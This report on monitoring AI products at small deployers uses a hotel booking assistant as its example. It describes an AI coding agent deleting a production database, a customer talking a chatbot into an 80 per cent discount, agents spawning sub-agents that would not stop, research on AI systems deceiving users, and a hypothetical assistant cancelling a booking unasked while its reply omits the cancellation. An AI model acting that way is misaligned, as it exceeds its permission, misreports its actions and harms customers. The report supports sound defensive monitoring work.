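# Minimum viable monitoring for small organisations that deploy AI products

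## Small deployers, their failures and what makes monitoring useful

Minimum viable monitoring is the smallest set of checks that a small organisation can keep up on an AI product once real people are using it. Such organisations seldom train their own model. They usually build their product on a language model that a provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs on its own machines and charges for by the request. The organisation that offers the product to customers is called the deployer. A large deployer can keep engineers on call around the clock, but a small one may have only a few hours a week for monitoring, and the people who do it also sell the product, answer the phone and write the code.

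### How the product works and what the deployer controls

At a hypothetical company, five people run an assistant that answers hotel guests by chat and can change their bookings. It handles about 1,000 conversations a week, nearly all of them in 50 busy hours, or roughly 20 an hour. The team can spare three hours a week for monitoring, which is under 11 seconds per conversation, so nobody will read them all.

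Suppose a guest asks to move a stay to Friday. The company's server receives the message and assembles a request to the provider. The request starts with the system prompt, the company's standing instructions to be polite, keep to hotel matters and never promise a refund. Next come passages found by searching the hotel's documents, such as the cancellation rules, and then the conversation so far. Last is a list of tools, which are operations the model may request, such as looking up a booking or changing its dates. The server sends all this with the company's API key, a secret code that the provider uses to recognise and bill a customer. The model returns either an answer for the guest or a structured request to run a tool with a certain booking number and date. If it requests a tool, the company's code runs the tool or refuses to, and passes the result back to the model, which then generates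 the reply.

The model never accesses the booking system directly, and this separation largely determines what the deployer controls. The company cannot alter the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or stop the provider from retiring an old version, but it controls nearly everything else. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists prompts, retrieval filters, stored memories, tool permissions, data sources and the model version as things a repair may have to change after an incident. Most of these are under the deployer's control. The paper also recommends that text from users or documents should never authorise an action by itself, and that ordinary code should check each request first. For the hotel assistant, this means that the server confirms that the guest owns the booking before changing any dates,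 whatever the model outputs.

### What counts as monitoring

In March 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field numbered AI 800-4. The survey treats a system as deployed once it is at least partly in operation. It defines monitoring as any measurement after that point, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. It excludes measurements of society at large, such as how many firms adopt AI.

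They sort the practice into six categories, each with a question:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operational: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and is its output good?
- security: can attackers or abusers get at it?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

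A five-person company has some business with each of the first five. It can measure next to nothing about the last.

The survey draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, which included participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Its main finding about methods is that practitioners have no trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one attendee remarked. Others asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools, or did not know what the plan was once someone had found an anomaly. Several named cost and the difficulty of hiring qualified people as obstacles. These findings are expert opinion. Rao and colleagues did not test the methods against each other, so a small deployer cannot learn from the survey which practice to drop first.

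Their definition is also so broad that a log file nobody ever opens counts as monitoring, because collecting data is a kind of measurement. That breadth does no harm in a survey, but a company with three hours a week needs a stricter definition, which should depend on how these products fail.

### The failures that matter

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, sorted 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms, by type of failure. An entry could count under more than one type. Unreliable behaviour appeared in 50.3 per cent of entries, harmful, biased or inappropriate output in 32.4 per cent, irresponsible or unintended use in 30.9 per cent and malicious use in 27.7 per cent. Leaks of private data from the model appeared in about 2 per cent. These shares are a poor guide to chat assistants, since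 43 per cent of the entries involve computer vision, including self-driving cars. The database may also undercount leaks, because it depends on what users and reporters can see, and the victim of a leak may never learn of it.

The same researchers interviewed 16 developers who build on models that others trained. Fourteen described testing their models for failures, and seven monitored inputs and outputs. In a separate survey of 86 practitioners, unintended use was rated the least important concern (still 4.21 out of 5), although it ranks third among the recorded incidents.

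Wrong answers are probably an assistant's most common failure, and they are hard to notice because the software reports no error when a model gives a fluent but false answer. A failure that triggers no error or alert is called a silent failure. Hinojosa recounts in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved traveller he could apply for a reduced fare up to 90 days after flying. He applied in time, with a death certificate, and the airline refused. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and awarded damages.

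Misuse can look just as ordinary from the outside. Hinojosa also describes a small British business, known from a February 2026 social media post, whose customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer a discount and then raise it. When the discount reached 80 per cent, the chatbot generated a coupon code. The shop's system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth over £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The first sign of a problem often comes from outside, and here the owner learned of it from the order itself.

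The damage from a stolen API key shows up on the provider's bill. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* reports that someone ran up $82,314 in two days in February on the account of three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month. This can happen without a break-in. In a forum post, *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a developer reports more than €54,000 of charges overnight after the team switched on an AI feature in a project whose browser key had no restrictions.

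Damaging actions are the fastest failures. In April 2026 an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, an American software company (Information Age, *Gone in 9 seconds*). PocketOS's customers were rental businesses, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written incident entry, reports a 30-hour outage. The agent was used by the company's own programmers and did not talk to customers, but any assistant with write access to a booking system poses the same risk on a smaller scale.

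The remaining failures are leaks, changes at the provider and outages. Natanzi and Tang point out that even when the model is safe, the search step can leak a private record by returning documents that the user should not see. They also list stale safety prompts and drift between model versions among the ways a running product goes wrong. The table illustrates all eight failures using the hotel assistant. Its times are rough judgements.

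| Failure | In the hotel assistant | Does an error message appear? | When most of the loss happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | A guest reads that late cancellation is free | No | Days later, when the guest cancels |
| Harmful content | A guest receives an insulting or dangerous reply | No | At once |
| Misuse | A guest talks the assistant into a discount | No | Between the chat and the stay |
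| Stolen API key | A stranger runs requests on the company's account | Rarely | Within hours or a day or two |
| Damaging action | The assistant cancels the wrong bookings | Rarely | Within seconds |
| Leaked records | A guest sees another guest's booking | No | At once |
| Upstream change | A new model version follows the system prompt less closely | No | Over weeks, a little each day |
| Outage | The chat window stops answering | Yes | Within minutes or hours |

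Only the outage reliably produces an error. The uptime checks that small web companies already run therefore cover one row in eight.

### Minimum viable, and the test for theatre

A practice is viable if staff can keep it up through an ordinary bad month, with a product launch and a colleague off sick. The set of practices is minimal if practices are added only until the next one would prevent too little harm to justify its hours, or until the three hours run out.

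The obvious candidates for cutting are practices that look like monitoring but have almost no chance of changing what happens. This report calls them theatre, a term taken from the security engineer Bruce Schneier. His *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) uses it for security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure", such as the radio tags that hospitals attach to newborns' ankles to prevent abductions, which happen to about one American baby in 375,000. Schneier defines theatre by its purpose, but this report defines it by its effect, because a conscientious team with no wish to reassure anybody can still produce it by building a dashboard and then becoming too busy to check it.

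A monitoring practice prevents harm only if a signal appears, someone sees it in time, that person is able to act, and the action changes the outcome.

A monitoring practice can detect a failure only if it measures something the failure changes. Response times stay the same when the assistant quotes last year's cancellation rules to every guest, but the provider's usage count jumps when a thief uses a stolen key. The same dashboard can therefore reveal stolen keys and miss wrong answers, so it makes little sense to ask whether a practice works without naming the failure.

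Whether anyone sees the signal in time depends on how long protection holds compared with how long detection and reaction take. Schwartau, who introduced this idea as time-based security in 1999, illustrates it with a jeweller's shop, where the window has to hold out for longer than it takes the alarm to go off and the police to arrive. Protection time must exceed detection time plus reaction time (P > D + R). Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, looked for real values of these times in a public database of security breaches. In 150 hacking and malware cases with an exact discovery time, discovery took 198 days on average, and only a third of the victims knew within 60 days. Only five cases had an exact figure for how long the thieves needed to carry the data out, which ranged from two days to two months. Four of the five also had a discovery time exact enough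 for comparison, and in all four the data had gone before anyone noticed. This is a very small sample and none of it concerns language models, but nothing in it suggests that victims usually discover a breach in time to stop the theft.

The hotel assistant's failures do harm at very different speeds. If it cancels bookings in a loop as fast as the PocketOS agent deleted data, D + R exceeds P for any human reader, and monitoring cannot stop the cancellations. Only a restriction the company set beforehand would help. If the assistant gives guests a wrong cancellation rule, the company has days to catch it. Suppose the wrong rule appears in one answer in ten, and two guests an hour read it, or about 100 in a week. Someone who notices on the first evening, after ten busy hours, has 20 guests to write to.

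Detecting a failure is useless if the person who detects it can't act on it. Farhang and Grossklags open with the hijacking of an Ethiopian Airlines flight in February 2014. The co-pilot himself told ground control that he had taken the plane, so detection could hardly have been faster. Yet he landed in Geneva at 6.02 in the morning without a Swiss escort, because the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 on weekdays. A five-person company has the same problem if an alert reaches the one colleague who lacks the password to the provider's account.

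Monitoring also needs to prompt action while it can still change the outcome. If somebody at Air Canada had spotted and corrected the wrong fare rule a day later, future travellers would have benefited, but the man who had already relied on it would not have unless the airline also wrote to him. The British shop owner was still able to cancel the order and refund the deposit. A solo developer in TechRadar's *$15K bill destroyed a solo developer's startup* revoked a misused key within minutes of the billing alert, but the charges had already reached $15,400.

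These premises fit into one line of arithmetic:

net value per year = N × L × s × t × a × e − C

*N* is the number of failures of this type per year, and *L* is the average loss from one, including the guest's ruined weekend as well as the company's refund. The chance that a signal appears is *s*. If it does, *t* is the chance that someone sees it in time, and *a* is the chance that this person can then act. The action saves a share *e* of the loss. *C* is the yearly cost of the practice, including staff time. Each chance is conditional on the step before it succeeding, so the chances can be multiplied.

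Security budgeting has long used this kind of calculation. *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, multiplies yearly incidents by the loss per incident and by the share of loss that a measure prevents, then subtracts the measure's cost. In its example, a firm has five virus attacks a year at €15,000 each. Antivirus software that blocks 80 per cent of them saves €60,000 and costs €25,000, for a net saving of €35,000. The test for theatre only splits ENISA's share of prevented loss into s × t × a × e, because the interesting question in monitoring is usually which of the four factors has fallen close to zero.

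Suppose an organisation has two failures a year, each causing a €5,000 loss, and a colleague checks for failures every week. Six in ten failures leave evidence in the material the colleague checks (s = 0.6). The check happens in all but about five weeks of the year (t = 0.9). The colleague usually has the access and knows what to do (a = 0.9). A fault that would have run for two weeks until a guest complained stops after one, which saves half the loss (e = 0.5). Multiplying these four values gives 0.243, so the weekly check averts €2,430 of the €10,000 in yearly losses.

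If the same signals go to a shared mailbox that people seldom open, t falls to 0.05 and the practice averts €135. The software and its charts are still the same.

If staff time costs an assumed €40 an hour, €2,430 pays for about 70 minutes a week and €135 pays for about four. One hour a week costs €2,080 a year, which is €350 less than the first amount and €1,945 more than the second. All three weekly hours cost €6,240 a year. With the same factors, they are worth their cost only if they cover failures worth nearly €26,000 a year, so the team has some reason not to use all of the time.

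Because the factors multiply, improving the weakest one helps most. For the neglected mailbox, a perfect detector (s = 1) would raise the averted loss from €135 to €225. Having a named person open the mailbox every week would instead raise it to €2,430. A second practice against the same failures averts less than the first, even with identical factors, because it can only act on the €7,570 that the first let through. It averts about €1,840, or less if both practices depend on the same colleague and that colleague is on holiday.

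ENISA concedes that every number in the formula is a guess, and reprints an example from Schneier. A firm estimates that a public embarrassment would cost $20 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, which justifies spending $2,000. If the finance chief puts the loss at $10 million, the budget halves. If a vendor puts the odds at 1 in 1,000, a product at ten times the price seems worth buying. ENISA advises firms to prefer their own history, so that six attacks in five years means 1.2 a year, but a new company has no history. The FAIR Institute's *Measuring the Return on Cyber Risk Reduction* faults the traditional formula for leaving out crucial factors.

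The result is therefore not very reliable as a forecast. The conclusion that the neglected mailbox is theatre is more reliable, because the mailbox and the weekly check differ by a factor of 18, and misjudging the size of the loss by a factor of two or three would not close that gap. A team can also check t directly, without estimating it, by looking up when somebody last opened the mailbox.

Nineteen failures that cost €1,000 each and one that costs €81,000 also average €5,000, but a five-person company may not survive the largest one. Expected value is the wrong guide for losses of that size, and a cap fixed in advance may be worth its cost even where the formula gives a poor return.

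### Hard cases

A log that nobody reads doesn't help a company notice failures, because t is zero, so a company that lists it as its way of noticing wrong answers is monitoring only for show. The log can still help settle disputes. If a hotel guest claims that the assistant promised free cancellation, the complaint prompts someone to open the log and check. This benefit needs a separate calculation, with disputes in place of failures. Suppose there are six disputes a year at €200 each, the record is complete in 90% of cases, a colleague finds it before the deadline 90% of the time and can then always settle the claim, and the record saves half the sum at stake. The log then prevents €486 in losses a year, and storage costs almost nothing. It is worth keeping if the team can find a conversation by booking number.

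When a company keeps a practice only because a law requires it, we have to decide whether L measures the company's loss or its guests'. Schneier saw this difference in the hospital's ankle tags for babies. A court may be moved more by a weeping mother than by abduction statistics, so the tags protect the hospital against a lawsuit whether or not they protect babies. Suppose a yearly form takes two hours and removes a one-in-fifty chance of a €10,000 fine. After the cost of the two hours, the company gains €120, but the guests gain nothing. It makes sense for the company to fill in the form with as little work as the law allows and not count it as monitoring. Schneier's warning that too much security theatre makes people feel safer than they are also applies here.

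A visible notice such as "we review conversations for misuse" falls outside the four factors. If it works, it lowers N by deterring some people from trying. TechTarget's *What is security theater?* quotes Schneier, who acknowledged in 2003 that security theatre does scare off stupid attackers and people who dislike risk.

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice service that rates crime-prevention programmes, rates warning messages for computer intruders as ineffective. It reviewed three randomised trials in which researchers let intruders break into decoy computers at American universities and showed some of them a warning. In one trial, with 660 compromised machines, a banner announcing continuous surveillance did not affect whether intruders typed commands on the first visit or whether they came back. In another, with 971 intrusions, the warning made visits shorter but not less frequent.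 The third found no effect on the commands the researchers tracked.

A more hopeful result comes from a chatbot on Pornhub's British site. The IWF's *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports that searches for child sexual abuse material fell after the chatbot began to interrupt them and offer help. It was displayed 2.8 million times over about 18 months, and there were 1,656 requests for information or support services. The setting was very different from the decoy trials, where people had already broken into a machine and may have expected to be watched. The chatbot appeared when people typed a search on a site they had entered lawfully.

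A guest idly trying to get a discount seems closer to the second group, though no trial has tested hotel guests. If misuse causes one €5,000 failure a year and a notice deters one offender in twenty, the notice saves an average of €250 a year for ten minutes' work. It does nothing against someone who has stolen the API key, because they never see the chat window. The notice also has to be true, because a company that promises to review conversations and reviews none is deceiving its guests, and the notice will deter misuse only until somebody tests it.

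## How failures of deployed AI products come to light

A small deployer can choose its checks better if it knows how AI products' failures usually come to light, and how many never do. If users nearly always notice first, a complaints address may be more useful than a dashboard. Most of the public evidence comes from incident databases, which are modelled on aviation's accident records but have no investigators of their own.

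### What the databases collect

Gao and colleagues took their 874 entries from the AI Incident Database, which accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. People submit news articles, court filings or social media posts, and human editors decide which to include. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database contained 1,460 incidents. The database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in things they happen to read.

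The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automated. It uses language models to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated stories. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, but some are duplicates because the Monitor can count the same event twice when articles about it appear more than four days apart. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 85 matching entries for 2024 and 2025, but only four individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories.

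A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). A failure that a company catches and quietly fixes therefore doesn't count as an incident.

Editors also have to decide how to count a fault that repeats. A chatbot can give thousands of people the same wrong answer, and one record may cover one victim or all of them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by the database's own editors, adds that they cannot find out some facts, such as how the deployer had configured the system or how many people it harmed. They may well be unable to find out how the company first noticed the problem, too.

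### Six filters between a failure and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters. Suppose the hotel assistant tells a guest that late cancellation is free. For this to become a database entry, it has to pass all of them:

1. Detection: the guest cancels, and the hotel charges a fee.
2. Attribution: the guest blames the assistant and not the small print.
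3. Recording: somebody keeps the conversation or a screenshot of it.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it, such as a journalist.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

If half of all cases passed each filter, one in 64 would reach the database. Nobody knows the real pass rates, and they must vary enormously. A fatal self-driving car crash, which a regulator investigates, passes nearly every filter, while a €90 cancellation fee probably stops at the fourth. According to Mengesha and colleagues, harm is most likely to reach the database when it is sudden and dramatic and the victim speaks English and has the means to complain loudly, and least likely when it is slow or diffuse.

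In their self-harm example, the AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The researchers used OpenAI's published figures on its users to estimate that chatbots mishandled about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. This rough estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, but even a tenfold error would leave far more mishandled conversations than database entries. The sixfold rise in entries is also misleading, because the estimated share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60 per cent to about a third as newer models handled them better. The estimated total still grew because far more people were having such conversations.

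Press attention distorts incident counts in both directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on AI insurance, notes that public interest in AI produces more reports, while individual failures attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is much stronger. Incident dates are also unreliable because databases typically record when a report appeared, which is days to months after the event according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

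Researchers who look outside the news find other failures. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) screened more than 183,000 transcripts shared by users of the social network X and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system showed signs of deceiving its user, ignoring instructions or similar behaviour. That is nearly half as many incidents as the AI Incident Database holds in total, although the two totals don't measure the same thing. Many of the 698 would never have made a news story.

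### The study of 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) appears to show who notices failures first. The study examines whether duties such as the EU AI Act's post-market monitoring leave any trace when a system fails. It started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and covered only 2020 to 2026. Screening for relevance to post-deployment governance left 1,123 incidents. Removing malicious misuse and pure misinformation left 568, and two more rounds of manual review removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other marginal cases.

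Internal monitoring detected 24 of the remaining 480 incidents, or 5.0 per cent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings brought the other 456 to light.

To judge compliance, the researchers ran an automated search of the report texts and the database's own fields for keywords that suggest monitoring, remedies or disclosure. This makes it practical to cover 480 cases, but the search can only find what reporters mentioned, and a reporter writing about a chatbot's bad advice has little reason to say whether the company samples its logs.

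The study's most striking contrast is also partly built into its scoring. The EU monitoring duty was at least partly met in 87.5 per cent of internally detected incidents, against 5.3 per cent of the rest. But the method of detection was one of the two inputs to this score, so an incident found by monitoring counted as evidence that monitoring existed. Under NIST's voluntary framework, which the researchers coded from the report texts, the gap is smaller, at 95.8 against 58.1 per cent.

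The 5 per cent figure also excludes misuse, such as stolen API keys and customers who talk a chatbot into a discount. This matters for a small deployer because a company may well be the first to discover such failures, from its bill or its order book.

### Does the 95 per cent show that monitoring fails?

A database of public failures can make internal monitoring look much less effective than it is. Suppose that monitoring catches 800 out of 1,000 failures. Companies repair these early, so only 0.5 per cent, or four, become public. Of the 200 failures that monitoring misses, 38 per cent, or 76, become public. In a database that records all 80 public cases, internal monitoring will account for only 5 per cent of discoveries, although it found 80 per cent of all failures.

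In this example a caught failure is 76 times less likely to become public than a missed one. The same calculation works for any catch rate. Call the catch rate *c*, and let *r* be the number of times likelier a missed failure is to become public. The database contains 19 outside discoveries for every internal one (456 against 24), so

r = 19 × c / (1 − c)

| Share of failures that monitoring really catches | How many times likelier a missed failure must be to become public |
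|---|---|
| 5% | 1 |
| 20% | 4.75 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 80% | 76 |
| 95% | 361 |

A ratio of 76 seems plausible. A hotel company that spots a wrong cancellation rule on the first evening writes to 20 guests, who probably have little reason to call a newspaper. The ratio would reach 76 if a caught failure were about 4.2 times less likely than an uncaught one to pass each of three filters. But nobody has measured the ratio, and the table is just as compatible with monitoring that catches one failure in twenty.

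Monitoring may also find a small share of failures because few companies do it, rather than because it works badly. If only one failure in ten happens at a company that monitors its product, and monitoring there catches half, it finds 5 per cent of all failures, even without any bias in which failures become public.

Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably underrepresents problems that companies found and fixed themselves, but they still recommend adopting internal monitoring first, based on the 24 cases. *The Agent Incident Registry*, a 2026 catalogue of failures by AI agents, is more cautious with its own data. It does not use its counts to estimate how common failures are or how well any control works, because "controls that hold are seldom reported". The same caution seems right for the 480 incidents. Those incidents do show that outsiders find many failures before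 the company does, or at least before it admits to them.

### Inside one company's records

A company's internal records can include failures that never become public. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed incidents that Microsoft logged internally from June 2020 to February 2024. Hundreds of thousands of these involved generative AI services such as Azure OpenAI, through which customers rent OpenAI's models. People reported 38.3 per cent of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 per cent of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Automatic monitors raised the rest.

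"People" here includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, so outsiders accounted for at most 38.3 per cent, far below 95. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft has far more monitoring than most companies and its log omits failures that nobody noticed. Still, the gap shows how much outsiders' measured share depends on whose records one reads.

The monitors were also less accurate on generative AI. False alarms made up 11.0 per cent of the generative AI incidents they raised, against 3.8 per cent for other services. Of the generative AI incidents that people raised, 6.6 per cent were false alarms. Excluding all false alarms barely changes the share of generative AI incidents that people raised, which becomes 39.4 per cent.

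Chen and colleagues offer several reasons. Nearly half (45.9 per cent) of the generative AI services were still in preview or development. Engineers had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with 25.9 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74.4 for other services.

Such monitors also miss bad answers because they don't check what the answers say, and this problem will remain after the early years. They track processor load, response times and throughput, or send regular test calls to see whether the service is running. One monitor in the paper raises an incident when more than 4 per cent of calls fail within an hour. When a model returns nonsense, the call still succeeds and the answer arrives on time in the right format, so somebody, often the user, has to read it to know that it's wrong. Invalid output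 made up 14.5 per cent of the severe incidents. Poor answers accounted for 10.7 per cent, and malfunctioning content filters, which let harmful text through or blocked harmless text, accounted for 3.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues say that users often reported incidents of invalid output, but don't give a percentage.

The other 85.5 per cent of severe incidents were slow or failing services and failed deployments. A company that rents its model leaves the provider to handle many of these problems. Wrong answers make up a larger share of the failures left to the company, so people would probably report more than 38.3 per cent of a small deployer's failures. Microsoft's thresholds wouldn't suit a small deployer either. At 20 conversations an hour with one call each, a single failed call would set off an alert with a 4 per cent limit.

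These figures are dated, because the services have matured since February 2024 and the share of incidents that people report may have fallen. In their 2026 review of the field, Sidhu and colleagues still cite the 38.3 per cent as their evidence that automatic detection is not enough. A newer study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), also examines incidents in a language-model serving system, but it processed no prompts or answers, so it is better evidence about infrastructure faults than about what users were told.

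*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) provides the most useful recent evidence, though it covers only one product. It documents silent failures in an AI agent system with 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, all of which reported success during most of the failures. A person looking at the product as a user would found the most failures, so the team set aside half an hour a week for this, during which nobody was allowed to write code. The paper acknowledges that it selected failures the tests had missed, which partly guaranteed that the tests would perform poorly. This selection does not explain why a person found more failures than the automatic methods other than the tests.

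The team also built an automated observer, a language model that criticises the previous day's output. According to a follow-up paper, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), this observer had ten silent failures. It invented one defect and twice blamed a mechanism that was working. The paper's first draft missed two of the ten failures, and a check against the log of code changes found them.

### How many failures are silent?

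For *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company post-mortems, academic papers and the press. She classified 19 of them (53 per cent) as silent, meaning that they triggered no alert and were revealed by an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. This figure excludes 14 composites she invented to illustrate rarer types.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Public cases | Silent | Median hours to detection |
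|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The tests or quality scores are themselves faulty | 5 | 5 | 720 |
| Safety and compliance | Output breaks a law or policy, or cites invented sources | 13 | 8 | 72 |
| Model drift | The model's behaviour shifts without notice | 4 | 2 | 120 |
| Integration | Prompts, document search or tool calls are at fault | 10 | 4 | 48 |
| Infrastructure | Servers fail or slow down | 4 | 0 | 2 |
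| All | | 36 | 19 | 72 |

The pattern is believable, because server faults set off ordinary alarms within hours, while a broken quality test can hide other failures for a month. The overall percentage of silent failures is less reliable. Failures in the evaluation class are silent by definition, because they occur in the tools that should have raised the alarm. Without that class, 14 of 31 cases are silent, or 45 per cent. Even if all 36 cases were a random sample, the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 37 to 68 per cent.

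The incidents are also far from a random sample. Bajaj chose ones with documented harm, many of them serious enough to reach a court or regulator. Some involve the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999 and has little in common with a chatbot. She assigned the labels herself. A second expert labelled 20 of the incidents and agreed with her every time, but that check covered only the type of failure, not whether it was silent.

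The timings also cast doubt on this figure. The paper says at one point that silent failures surface weeks to months later, but if 19 of the 36 failures had taken weeks, the median could not be 72 hours. The "silent" label apparently records how someone found a failure, regardless of the delay. The dataset is good evidence that ordinary monitoring can miss serious failures of several kinds, but it does not reliably show that monitoring misses about half of them.

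### What is known about small deployers

None of these studies sorts incidents by the size of the organisation that deployed the system. The nearest substitute comes from *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which found that one of 16 big technology firms had developed or deployed the system in 35 per cent of 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The remaining 65 per cent can't be used as a figure for small companies, because it includes incidents involving police forces, other government bodies and anonymous makers of deepfakes.

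Richards and colleagues recognise one type of incident similar to the hotel assistant's, in which a business or individual deploys a large company's language model. Their example is an AI-generated sitcom that the streaming site Twitch suspended for a transphobic routine. They found no official response in any incident of this type, so the database contains no public statement from these deployers about what they noticed or when.

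Larger and newer collections of incidents don't show how failures at small organisations come to light. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examines 1,901 incidents, but only at companies registered with the US securities regulator, and warns that the incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking organisations. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children but doesn't record who deployed the AI or which channel each report came through.

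The small-company failures that become public do so because they are spectacular, such as an 80 per cent discount or a database deleted in nine seconds. These cases can show that a failure is possible, how fast it does damage and whether a particular safeguard would have stopped it. They don't let a company estimate *N*, the number of failures it should expect in a year, because nobody counts the assistants that went a year without incident. They don't let it estimate *s* either, because that would require knowing about the failures that never surfaced.

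A deployer can roughly estimate how many failures it has missed, using a method that epidemiologists use to estimate missed cases of a disease. The method needs two separate ways of finding failures. Suppose that over three months, staff at the hotel company find ten different wrong answers by reading conversations, guests complain about eight, and four are on both lists. Staff found four of the eight that guests reported, which suggests that they find about half of all failures. The total would then be around 20. The two lists together contain 14, so about six failures are on neither. With numbers this small, one more match would noticeably change the estimate. The method also assumes that the lists are independent, which they probably aren't, because staff may well miss the same subtle errors that guests miss. In that case, the true total is higher than 20 and staff find less than half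 of the failures.

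## Keeping records of conversations

An organisation can compare the failures its staff find with the ones guests report only if it can look up each conversation afterwards. It also needs a record to answer a guest's complaint fairly. But stored conversations can leak, and in 2025 and 2026 several AI companies left theirs publicly accessible.

### Logs, traces, metrics and audit trails

A log lists events in chronological order. One line might record that the cancellation tool ran successfully at 14:02:07. A trace links all the steps behind one answer, from the guest's message through the document search and the tool calls to the reply. A metric is a number calculated from many events, such as 37 cancellations today. An audit trail records who changed or opened something, in a form those people can't edit unnoticed. It would show that a colleague rewrote the system prompt on Tuesday afternoon,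 or exported 400 transcripts.

Conversation logs let a company calculate metrics at any time, and they preserve the text, which can't be recovered from metrics. Default web server logs aren't much help because they leave out this text.

### The smallest useful record

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre publishes a detailed list of what to log for a language model. It includes the conversation, malware alerts from the machines that run AI agents, unusual uploads and where each answer appeared. A five-person company can start by logging eleven fields.

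| Field | A question the company can't answer without it |
|---|---|
| Time | Had the hotel already changed the rule when the guest read it? |
| Pseudonymous user | Did one person open five chats to push for a bigger discount? |
| Conversation identifier | Which messages and tool calls belong together? |
| Prompt version | Did the trouble start with Tuesday's edit to the system prompt? |
| Model version | Did the answers change when the provider's model did? |
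| Input | Did the guest ask to cancel, or only ask about the fee? |
| Retrieved document identifiers | Which guests got answers based on last year's rules? |
| Tool calls with arguments | Which booking did the model ask to change, and to what date? |
| Output | What did the assistant promise? |
| Errors | Did the price look-up fail before the assistant quoted a price? |
| Cost | Which conversation used €40 of model time? |

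The pseudonymous user is a random code that stands for the guest. A separate table, which fewer people can open, links the code to a name. A document identifier needs a version number, because once somebody edits the page, the name "cancellation rules" no longer shows which text the AI used. The record of each tool call needs the result as well as the arguments. The Isle of Man list also suggests recording how much data a tool returned, which is an easy way to spot a leak. A look-up that normally returns one booking and suddenly returns 300 is worth investigating.

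Recording the cost of each call shows which conversations ran up the monthly bill. Cost is also the field a company would most easily leave out, since the provider sends a total anyway. PostHog's *Minimum viable AI observability*, a guide for small teams, reports that the company's own AI agent was re-reading files, repeating finished work and starting sub-agents that didn't reliably stop. According to the guide, the company noticed only because it had recorded the cost of each call. PostHog sells the software that did the recording, so this is a vendor's anecdote, although the faults it describes are ordinary.

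The company needs a short audit trail alongside these fields, with a line for every change to the prompt, model, documents or tool permissions. For three or four changes a week, a shared file with an edit history is enough.

### A disputed cancellation

A guest arrives at a hotel in July and there is no room for her. The booking system shows that the AI assistant cancelled her reservation in March. She says she only asked what cancelling would cost.

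A colleague searches the records for booking 4471 and finds the trace. The guest's message asked only about the fee, so she is right and the hotel owes her a room. The document search returned version 7 of the cancellation rules, and the server sent them to the model with version 12 of the system prompt. The model then requested the cancellation tool for booking 4471. The tool reported success, and the assistant's reply quoted a fee of €90 but did not mention the cancellation.

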